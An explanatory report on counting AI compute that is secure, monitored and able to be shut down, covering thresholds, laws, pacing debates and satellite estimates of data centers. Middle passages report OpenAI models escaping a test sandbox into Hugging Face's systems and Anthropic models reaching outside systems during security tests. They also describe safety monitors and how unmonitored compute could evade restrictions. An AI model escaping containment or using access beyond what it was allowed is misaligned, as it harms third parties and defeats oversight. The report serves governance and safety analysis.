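# Measuring how much AI computing power is secure, monitored and able to be shut down

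## How AI compute is counted, and what the counts leave out

Compute means either the hardware used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models or the amount of calculation that hardware does. Companies, researchers and governments count it in chips, arithmetic operations, megawatts or dollars. These measures of size do not show whether a thief could copy the models on a data center's servers, whether anyone besides the user can see what the machines are doing, or how fast somebody could switch them off. Work on measuring those things is scattered across computer security, chip design, auditing and emergency planning. Nobody appears to publish a combined figure, so a count of secure, monitored and stoppable compute is for now only a proposal, which has to be assembled from that work.

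### Data centers, training and serving

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers for training and running AI systems. The computers use specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), packed tightly into cabinets called racks. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer by the research group Epoch AI, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. This is why AI data centers use liquid cooling and often have a power plant next door.

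Developers use these machines for two different jobs. In training, they run a model over a huge amount of data and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, defines weights as numbers that scale the signals passing between the network's neurons. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without paying for the training.

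The other job is answering users' requests, which is called serving the model, or inference. One answer takes far less computation than a training run, but a popular model may have hundreds of millions of users. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, puts the cumulative compute for serving at up to several orders of magnitude above that for training. Training usually ties up one large cluster for a limited period, while serving runs many separate copies of the model, which can be on different machines in different places.

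The company that makes an AI model often does not own the machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone who wants to use AI chips must possess them or, more commonly, rent them from a cloud provider. Large sites cost tens of billions of dollars and take about two years to build, so developers have good reason to work with other companies. Crusoe, an infrastructure company, is building the Stargate Abilene site in Texas for OpenAI, and Anthropic's Project Rainier is a joint undertaking with Amazon. Under such arrangements, the company that controls the power supply may know little about the workload, and the developer may have no access to that supply. Outsiders may know even less. Epoch AI writes that once a data center is running, it is often uncertain who is using the compute inside.

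### One cluster in every unit

AI compute is counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run's size is measured in FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, just as a car's distance is measured in miles and its speed in miles per hour. People often confuse the two. The CSIS comparison, for example, describes the legal thresholds as operations per second, but they are totals. The numbers are so large that they are written as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

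Chips of different generations vary too much in speed for a simple count to be very informative, so analysts convert counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates Stargate Abilene's power demand at full size, the cost of its construction and equipment, and its speed. The other rows below are calculated from these estimates, assuming that the chips are Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and that the speed refers to calculations with 8-bit numbers.

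| Measure | Stargate Abilene at full size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1,000 to 1,200 megawatts | estimate |
| Cost | $32 billion | estimate |
| Speed | 2×10^21 FLOP per second | estimate |
| Chips | about 400,000 GPUs | speed ÷ 5×10^15 per GPU |
| H100-equivalents | about 1 million | speed ÷ 2×10^15 per H100 |
| Calculation in 90 days at full speed | about 1.6×10^28 FLOP | speed × 7.8 million seconds |

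This count depends heavily on the 8-bit assumption, because chips calculate faster with shorter numbers and Epoch AI doesn't state a number format for its estimate. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and at twice that with 8-bit ones. If the estimate were for 16-bit numbers, Abilene would have 2 million H100-equivalents and 800,000 GPUs. The racks alone would then draw more than 1.1 gigawatts, leaving almost no power for cooling, so the estimate is probably for 8-bit numbers. But Epoch AI also puts Abilene at more than 250 times the computing power of the cluster that likely trained GPT-4, which had 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips at 3×10^14 FLOP per second each. That A100 speed is for 16-bit numbers, so if Abilene's figure is for 8-bit numbers, the ratio with both measured at 16 bits would be nearer 130.

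All these speeds are also peaks, which a chip would reach only if it never had to wait for data, and real workloads wait a great deal. Engineers call the share of peak speed that a job achieves its model FLOP utilization. Well-tuned jobs typically reach 35 to 50 percent, and poorly tuned ones 10 to 20 percent. For example, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 model was trained on about 100,000 H100-equivalents and took about 5×10^26 FLOP in total. Training would have taken 58 days at the cluster's 16-bit peak, but about 145 days at 40 percent utilization.

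The gap between peak and used capacity complicates hardware registers. Better software can raise a data center's useful output by half without adding chips or power, and the register would show no change. Someone could also use the unused capacity to run undeclared work.

### Why governments took an interest

Sastry and colleagues, in what remains the fullest statement of the case for governing AI through compute, rest it on four properties.

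Compute is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips in one place, with enough power and cooling to run them. It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object that is unavailable to others while in use, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it, most simply by unplugging the network cable or the power. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their specifications. It also comes from very few suppliers. At the time of the paper, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center GPUs. Data and algorithms compare badly on most of these points; for example, no one can take back an algorithm once it has been published.

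These claims are about what a government or an owner could do, which is not necessarily what they can do today. Finding a data center does not reveal which models are on it. Sastry and colleagues concede that learning this would require the owner to monitor the machines and report on them, which raises privacy problems, and to distinguish AI work from everything else that most data centers host. Excludability is limited too. Sastry and colleagues say owners can easily expel hackers after detecting the intrusion, but an intruder who has already copied the weights no longer needs the victim's chips. A stolen model can run on relatively little hardware, and finding out where is extremely difficult.

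### Compute thresholds

So far, the law has used compute mainly to decide which models deserve attention. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or closer scrutiny applies. Thresholds are based on training compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because developers can estimate it before training starts and regulators can verify it afterwards. Training at that scale also costs millions of dollars, so universities and small firms fall below the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using thresholds as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, since training compute is an imprecise guide to how much harm a model could do.

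The first threshold in force came from a U.S. executive order that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required reports on any single-site cluster whose theoretical peak exceeded 10^20 operations per second, a twentieth of Abilene's estimated speed. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

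After the order ended, California and New York adopted its threshold of 10^26 operations to define a "frontier model" in laws signed in late 2025. Illinois followed with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. All three laws apply their heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A bipartisan discussion draft for a federal law, the Great American AI Act of 2026, also includes the 10^26 figure. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws.

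The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. The European Commission's *Article 51*, current to July 27, 2026, still sets it at 10^25 FLOP. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain its cybersecurity. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, with later updates). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

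The 10^25 FLOP threshold probably no longer picks out the right models. At 40 percent utilization, the GPT-4 cluster would have needed about 39 days to perform 10^25 operations, while Abilene would need three and a half hours. CSIS, drawing on Epoch AI's estimates as of May 2026, found three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These counts are best read as minimums, because Epoch AI can only estimate models with enough public information. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had already pressed for a higher threshold to ease the load on local firms. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months, and the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold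 a looming test*.

One argument for lowering the thresholds instead is that algorithms are improving. By one estimate cited in the law-journal article, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training compute every nine months. If that rate has held since the American order of late 2023, the compute needed to train a given model has fallen by a factor of sixteen in three years. A model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP then would take about 6×10^24 now, which is below both thresholds. Regulators and researchers also disagree about what to count. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training (the long first stage on general data), while the EU total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

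Even a better threshold would measure only how much computation went into producing a model's weights, not where those weights are now or what hardware is running them.

### Secure, monitored, stoppable

Three further properties would describe the hardware as it stands today. Secure compute is compute in facilities that have shown they meet a stated security level, such as one of the five defined by the research organization RAND, which range from protection against amateur attackers to protection against the most capable states. Monitored compute is compute whose workloads leave records that someone other than the user can check. Stoppable compute is compute a named party can halt within a stated time. Figures for these properties are close to meaningless without details of which security level is met, who can check the records, and who can halt the compute and how quickly.

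Lawmakers have addressed these properties mainly through rules about models. Nearly all the frameworks that CSIS compared require developers to protect their model weights. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that was vetoed, went much further. It would have placed duties on operators of computing clusters, including knowing who their customers were, and would have required the ability to shut a model down fully. That "kill switch" requirement was among the bill's most controversial parts, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes one.

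Suppose two clusters are each a tenth the size of Abilene, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a little over 100 megawatts of power and a cost of $3.2 billion. At the first, outside specialists have tried to break in and have confirmed that the site meets the security level its owner advertises. The servers keep signed records of every job, which an inspector can read. The shift supervisor has the authority to halt everything, and doing so took eight minutes in the last drill.

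At the second cluster, staff from several contractors have physical access to machines that hold unencrypted weights. The owner rents the whole site to one customer and knows little about the customer's activity beyond how much electricity it uses. Shutting the cluster down would require the customer's consent, but nobody has decided who would ask for it, and nobody has tried a shutdown. A national inventory of AI compute would count each cluster as 100,000 H100-equivalents.

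## The case for counting secure, monitored and stoppable compute, and the case against

Nobody seems to have proposed outright that governments or companies count secure, monitored and stoppable compute alongside GPUs, gigawatts and dollars. The closest proposal, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), covers only the monitored part. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants outside auditors to verify how much compute AI companies use for research, safety work and customers. The case for a wider count draws on four arguments that people have mostly made about other things. Containment capacity here means the amount of compute that is secure, monitored and stoppable at once, each to a stated standard.

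### Protection can run out before chips do

The first argument for counting this compute has two premises. One is that a developer will train or run its most capable models only on hardware with certain protections, by choice or because the law requires it. The other is that this hardware can run out while ordinary chips are still available. If both are true, the amount of protected hardware limits what the developer can do with those models, and a count of all chips overstates that capacity.

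Suppose a developer has a million H100-equivalents, of which 300,000 meet the standard for its newest model. Buying another 500,000 that don't meet the standard would raise its total by half but wouldn't let it do any more with that model. Upgrading 100,000 of its existing ones to meet the standard would raise the amount of compute it can use for the model by a third.

OpenAI came close to this position in August 2026. In July, some of its models escaped their sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code) during a test of hacking skills and got into the systems of the code-hosting firm Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). On August 7, tests of an unreleased model called Astra suggested that it might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's risk framework.

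OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to the break-in. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models it meant to deploy. On August 18 its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a "significant number" of Astra workloads were waiting to move to environments that met the new security requirements. OpenAI had the chips and the workloads, but too few environments that met its own requirements.

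Monitoring also uses compute. In OpenAI's new system, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (the small chunk of text a model produces at each step) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors, with wide variation between workloads. The system covers only the riskier work, such as training runs in which a capable model can use tools, so the overhead is a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute. If the developer with 300,000 protected H100-equivalents monitored everything at the same overhead, it would have 250,000 left for the work itself.

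In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models called for higher standards than it could then meet. It wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei was ready to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

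Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on October 26, had also mentioned a delay of more than a month, meant to protect a frontier model's weights from theft. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't date the delay or name the model. The delay could be an earlier one, or the filing could have described the same one before it began.

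These cases show that protection delayed particular runs, but the argument needs more than that. Each delay was partly about alignment, which a count of hardware wouldn't measure. OpenAI, for instance, wanted to see how its models behaved in smaller training runs before it started the largest one. The limits were also self-imposed. Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down when OpenAI paused in August. Anthropic changed course about three months later.

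The effect on progress was probably small, too. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. Chips are also still a limit. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as showing roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, and expects Anthropic to need more.

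### Secure data centers take years

The second argument is that highly secure data centers take years to build, and a developer needs one before it has a model that a hostile state would go to great lengths to steal. Security specialists expect data centers at SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, to take longer than most. A chip count doesn't show whether there will be too few secure sites, so somebody should count those sites, including the ones under construction, well before anyone needs them.

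The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic show how little can change in a few weeks. In six weeks, a developer can rewrite access rules, isolate networks and fix software, but it can't come close to rebuilding a site or replacing its chips. Even an ordinary large data center takes about two years to build, so a developer that discovers the shortage when a model is ready is at least that late.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* finds that highly secure data centers for running finished models are possible today with proven technologies, and recommends starting detailed design and prototyping now. If that's right, much of the lead time depends on when someone decides to start. This makes a count more useful, because having zero secure sites under construction would reflect a choice that companies could reverse. But the finding may not apply to training, which usually needs one large cluster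 of tightly connected chips.

A shortage of secure compute can also be worse than it appears from the number of secure sites. Jang points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that one poorly protected chip or data center is enough to expose weights that are well guarded everywhere else. Jang's example is Anthropic, which by November 2025 had partnerships with all three major cloud providers and was running its models on chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, each with a different security architecture. If 90 percent of a developer's compute meets SL4, the rest meets SL2, and both parts hold the same weights, a thief would go to the SL2 sites, so none of the developer's compute gives that model SL4 protection.

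The argument therefore supports a forecast with dates, because a single figure for today's secure compute would arrive too late to be a warning. The forecast would also require guessing how much compute future models will need at each security level, and those guesses could easily be several times too high or too low.

### Prohibited work can move

Lifland's argument concerns pacing, his term for deliberately delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability. Any pacing scheme has to restrict something, such as training runs or the compute used for research. Even a rule that only requires safeguards must specify what happens to companies that lack them, and usually they are barred from certain work. All of this work needs compute, so an obvious way around the rule is to "do prohibited things with compute that isn't effectively monitored", in Lifland's words. A restriction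 can therefore be enforced only as far as somebody can account for the compute. Lifland makes an exception only for measures as extreme as shutting off the GPUs.

The auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see is doing what the company claims, and that no compute they can't see is doing something else. Lifland illustrates the difficulty with a rule that a company must wait before using a new model in its own research. Auditors would have to distinguish the company's internal workloads from its customers' and check that no internal workload was running the new model. They would also have to check that the company wasn't getting the same research done through a publicly available copy of its model, or through a competitor's model.

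This is the best of the four arguments, because it doesn't depend on how cautious any particular company is. But it implies that the unmonitored remainder matters, and that remainder can be large even when the monitored share is high. Suppose auditors can account for 95 percent of a million H100-equivalents. The other 50,000, running for 90 days at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak speed, would perform about 1.6×10^26 operations, more than the 10^26 at which the American state laws start to apply. A report would have to give the remainder in H100-equivalents as well as the percentage, and it would need a total that didn't come from the company.

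Even a small share of compute that isn't secure, monitored and stoppable can matter for research on better algorithms, because the experiments can be much smaller than a frontier training run. Lifland thinks restrictions should cover this research. If a government delays only the training runs, improved software accumulates unused, and progress may jump when the runs go ahead. In the meantime, China could steal the software, or other developers could get it in more ordinary ways.

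The argument also supports the monitored part of containment capacity much better than the other two parts. How much the other two matter depends partly on a dispute about which restrictions to adopt. Amodei sees two ways to slow AI down: limiting the compute for AI research and development, or blocking the training and deployment of new models that lack matching safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Lifland prefers the first. A cap on research compute requires nearly complete monitoring but has little to do with security. Amodei's approach would make secure compute valuable in itself, since companies could be required to have it before training or deploying a new model. If Lifland is right, this approach would still need monitoring to catch companies that went ahead anyway.

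### Counting might lead to building

The last argument for a published count is that it would lead companies to invest more in security by making it easier to compare. Companies invest in what customers, investors, recruits and officials reward, and these groups can reward only what they can compare. At present they can compare chips and gigawatts far more easily than security.

Amodei describes something similar as a "Race to the Top". Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, so his account deserves some discounting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may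 name a practice partly to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead competitors about how much it matters to recruits.

There are a few hints that companies can also gain financially from security measures. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its training delay, though one movement in one company's share price is very weak evidence. Creative Strategies' *Confidential AI* reports that cloud customers in regulated industries pay 20 to 30 percent more for confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. The consultancy calls this a working estimate that it has yet to trace to actual price lists. However, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow it relative to competitors and hurt revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic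 Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

All of this concerns visible practices rather than a published number. Publishing a number also creates a problem, because companies build toward whatever raises it. If every site at SL3 or above counted equally, many sites would probably be built to exactly SL3. This is the weakest of the four arguments, and the others don't depend on it.

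### Models don't stay in buildings

The most basic objection is that a data center's security matters only while the model exists nowhere else, and copies can get out in several ways that don't involve a break-in.

One is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert, industrial-scale campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts, that let competitors approach frontier capabilities for a fraction of the time and cost. The resulting models often lack comparable safeguards. Anthropic has early evidence that its new defenses have cut the data these campaigns collect by around 90 to 99 percent. But the attackers come in as customers, so even a building secured to SL5 would not keep them out. Other developers publish their weights. Anthropic regards such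 models as a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities, and notes that they are free to use apart from the compute needed to run them.

The usual reply is that copies also need chips, and that running a million copies takes a great many. This is true of large-scale use, but it helps much less when the danger is a single copy in the wrong hands.

A better reply is to accept the objection and narrow the count. Containment capacity measures how well somebody can hold a model that hasn't got out. It is effectively zero for a model whose weights have been published or stolen, however good the original data center was, so anyone reporting it honestly would have to say which models the figure covers. The capacity being counted also gives no protection against distillation, except where monitoring of customers' accounts detects it.

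### Testing the model instead

If the worry is what models can do, testing them seems more direct than counting compute. The Astra result, for example, was one of the two main causes of OpenAI's August slowdown, and an inventory of data centers would not have revealed that Astra might be very good at hacking. A count of protected compute is also meaningless without knowing what needs protecting, because a weak model can safely run anywhere.

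OpenAI learned from the Astra test that it needed more protection, but it then had to find out how much it had, because the test didn't measure how many of its environments could safely hold such a model. Lifland gives capability measurements roughly this role alongside an account of the compute, and considers them necessary for some pacing schemes and highly desirable for all of them.

Developers can run the decisive tests only on a model that they have at least partly trained, and by then the weights exist and need guarding. Interpreting the results takes judgment, and Lifland sees no way to avoid disputes over it in the present state of risk assessment. Dangerous tests also need secure, monitored machines. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a capability test.

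### What a good score would permit

A high figure for containment capacity might do harm by making expansion look safe. Under the approach Amodei prefers, a company whose safeguards meet the standard may train the next model. The more protected compute a company has, the sooner it can start training. Amodei considers this a useful incentive.

Mowshowitz objects to its underlying assumption that AI's risks will be acceptable if companies run their operations very well and are moderately cautious. He says Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, a developer could put all its compute in monitored SL5 facilities with a tested off switch and still train a model that nobody knows how to control, and refining the count would not fix this. A government could make a good score only one of several conditions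 for approval, but companies with good scores would constantly press it to accept the score alone.

False assurance is easier to fix. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had accessed outside computer systems during security tests. The test instructions required internet access to be blocked, but someone had misconfigured the environment and it stayed connected. The unauthorized sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. An inventory based on those instructions would have listed the machines as isolated. The remedy is to count only compute that somebody has recently tested, and to publish the failures with the total.

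Better records would also help clear up some existing doubts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic's delay might be "safety-washing", since the company could have just finished pre-training other models and planned to spend the following weeks on later training stages anyway. Another commenter trusted that a whistleblower would come forward if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. An independently checked record of how Anthropic used its chips from November to January would be a sounder basis for judging the delay.

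### The cost falls unevenly

Protection is expensive, and large firms can afford it more easily. OpenAI told reporters that it would not charge customers for its new monitoring, which is possible only for a company with enough money to cover the cost itself. In *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, eWeek predicts that the extra 20 percent will reduce profit margins and make it harder for companies to build frontier models. Experts interviewed for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the compute cost of OpenAI's investigation into the Hugging Face break-in at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI could absorb that expense, but it would seriously hurt a startup.

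Fixed costs, such as guards, hardened buildings, security engineers and outside testers, favor large developers, which can spread them over far more chips. A monitoring overhead of 20 percent gives them no such advantage, because it takes the same share of a small cluster as of a large one.

Governments can reduce the problem by requiring protection only for the most capable models, much as the state laws impose their heaviest duties only on the largest developers. Few small firms train such models. A small firm that does could rent protected compute from a large cloud provider and share the fixed costs with the provider's other customers. But the firm would then depend on a company that could switch off its models and may also be a competitor.

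## What can be seen from outside a data center

Outsiders can estimate the size of a large data center without its owner's help, because much of the equipment that powers and cools the chips is outdoors. Epoch AI publishes the most detailed estimates of this kind. They provide the best public totals for calculating what share of AI compute is secure, monitored or stoppable, but they are quite uncertain, and some depend on the companies' own statements.

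### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find AI data centers. They start with a lead, such as a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. If it names only a town or county, they search satellite images of the area for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. For instance, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

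Permits supply some of the details that images lack. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup power to cover the site's peak demand, so the total generator capacity is a rough guide to the site's size. It is becoming less reliable because more of the largest AI sites now have far less backup power than their peak demand.

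If nobody has disclosed the number of chips, the estimate usually rests on cooling. Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power the computers can draw. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, the researchers built a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. They then apply two formulas:

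- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the most power that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than that equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's total power capacity to its IT power. The default is 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for all others.

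The researchers calculate the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the servers and network. They often have to guess the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) applies the method to a site in Memphis, Tennessee. The owner is SpaceXAI, the AI developer formerly called xAI, which SpaceX has since acquired. In September 2025, images showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to support about 200 megawatts. SpaceX's stock market prospectus later described the first cluster as roughly 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the servers alone. Adding 14 percent for the other computing equipment gives 239 megawatts. Each of these processors matches about two and a half H100s, so the cluster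 has 278,000 H100-equivalents.

### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI says an IT power estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For a site estimated at 500 megawatts, the range is about 360 to 700 megawatts. Based on the specifications, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Its predictions have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of the available reference values, but this is a weaker test than it appears because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same values.

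The model's best result is for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers that each have two fans 5.5 meters across. It predicted 210.5 megawatts of cooling, and the water flow stated in a permit implies about 212. Estimates for Stargate Abilene were less consistent, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building across six sources. The researchers settled on 147.

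The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. That was plainly too much for a building of that size, but an error of 30 percent would have been much harder to notice.

An estimate of a site's computing power can be wrong about the chips as well as the power. The latest figures for Colossus 2 imply about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), on a Chinese site that uses Huawei's own chips, implies about 480. Someone who measured Horinger's power perfectly but assumed it had the same chips as Colossus 2 would estimate about 2.5 times its actual computing power.

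Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz raised roughly this objection in late 2024, when they argued that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concedes that the images can't show chips but defends their use for broad estimates of capacity. Evidence since then suggests that Heim and Pilz were right about the chips but too pessimistic about capacity, at least where permits and company filings are also available.

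### The share of the world's compute on the map

The database covered 13 large American sites when it launched in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that they held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had delivered. The latest version covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power.

As of December 3, 2026, those sites held an estimated 46 percent of the AI compute deployed worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The world total could therefore be from 1.3 to 3.3 times what is on the map. The increase since launch is also a little smaller than it looks, because the first figure was a share of all chips delivered and the new one is a share of only those installed.

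Colossus 2 is now the largest known site, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked it second, at 946 megawatts, behind Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts. Sites are growing so fast that a percentage of secure compute would need dates for both the secure compute and the total.

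### Who uses the chips

The estimate of the world total starts from the revenue of chip makers such as Nvidia, which the researchers convert into a number of chips using prices and product mix, so it doesn't depend on finding data centers. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a chip maker may record a sale when the chips reach a server assembler, weeks or months before they run in a data center.

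By the end of 2025, vendors had sold chips totaling about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The difference of 4 million is more than twice OpenAI's capacity at the time.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to how much compute an AI developer uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, while Google and Meta use much of theirs for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates separately how much compute each of five leading developers had at the end of 2025.

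| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | OpenAI's disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | a leaked OpenAI memo crediting Anthropic with 1.4 gigawatts |
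| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | company statements about the Colossus sites |

For OpenAI, the researchers convert gigawatts into chips by assuming that its purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix each year. A separate calculation from its reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million chips, close to the first estimate. The figures for Google and Meta are much less certain. DeepMind's share of Google's working chips could be from 32 to 67 percent, and Epoch AI calls its range for Meta's lab "vibe-sy".

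The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million operating under the three-month assumption. Epoch AI says only that the five probably had less than half of the world's compute, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a much more precise estimate.

Suppose auditors had confirmed that a million of OpenAI's H100-equivalents were secure at the end of 2025. Those would have been between 46 and 80 percent of OpenAI's compute, depending on where the true total fell in the interval. They would also have been 5 percent of all the chips sold, or 8 percent of those operating, if installation takes six months.

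The total also depends on what one is trying to protect. OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the machines on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which could add as much as about 25 percent to it. A count of secure compute should include those machines because they also run OpenAI's models, though it makes sense to leave them out of a count of the compute OpenAI can direct to research. Anthropic's figure already includes the equivalent machines at its cloud partners.

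A bigger problem is that the estimates for OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the two narrowest in the table relative to their size, rely on the companies' own disclosures, so auditors couldn't use them to check those companies. Chip sales provide an independent upper limit, but 20 million is too high to narrow the estimate for any single developer.

### What the images show about security, monitoring and shutdown

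High-resolution images can show a site's perimeter, entrances, roads and vehicles, as well as its power and cooling equipment. They can't show the racks or anything else inside a finished building. Two sites with identical fences could be several levels apart on RAND's security scale, because much of the difference between levels is in the networks, the servers and who has access to them.

Images are more useful for catching false or premature claims about construction. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus site, which had permits for 15.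 The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. An inspector could use similar images to catch an undeclared building or power plant.

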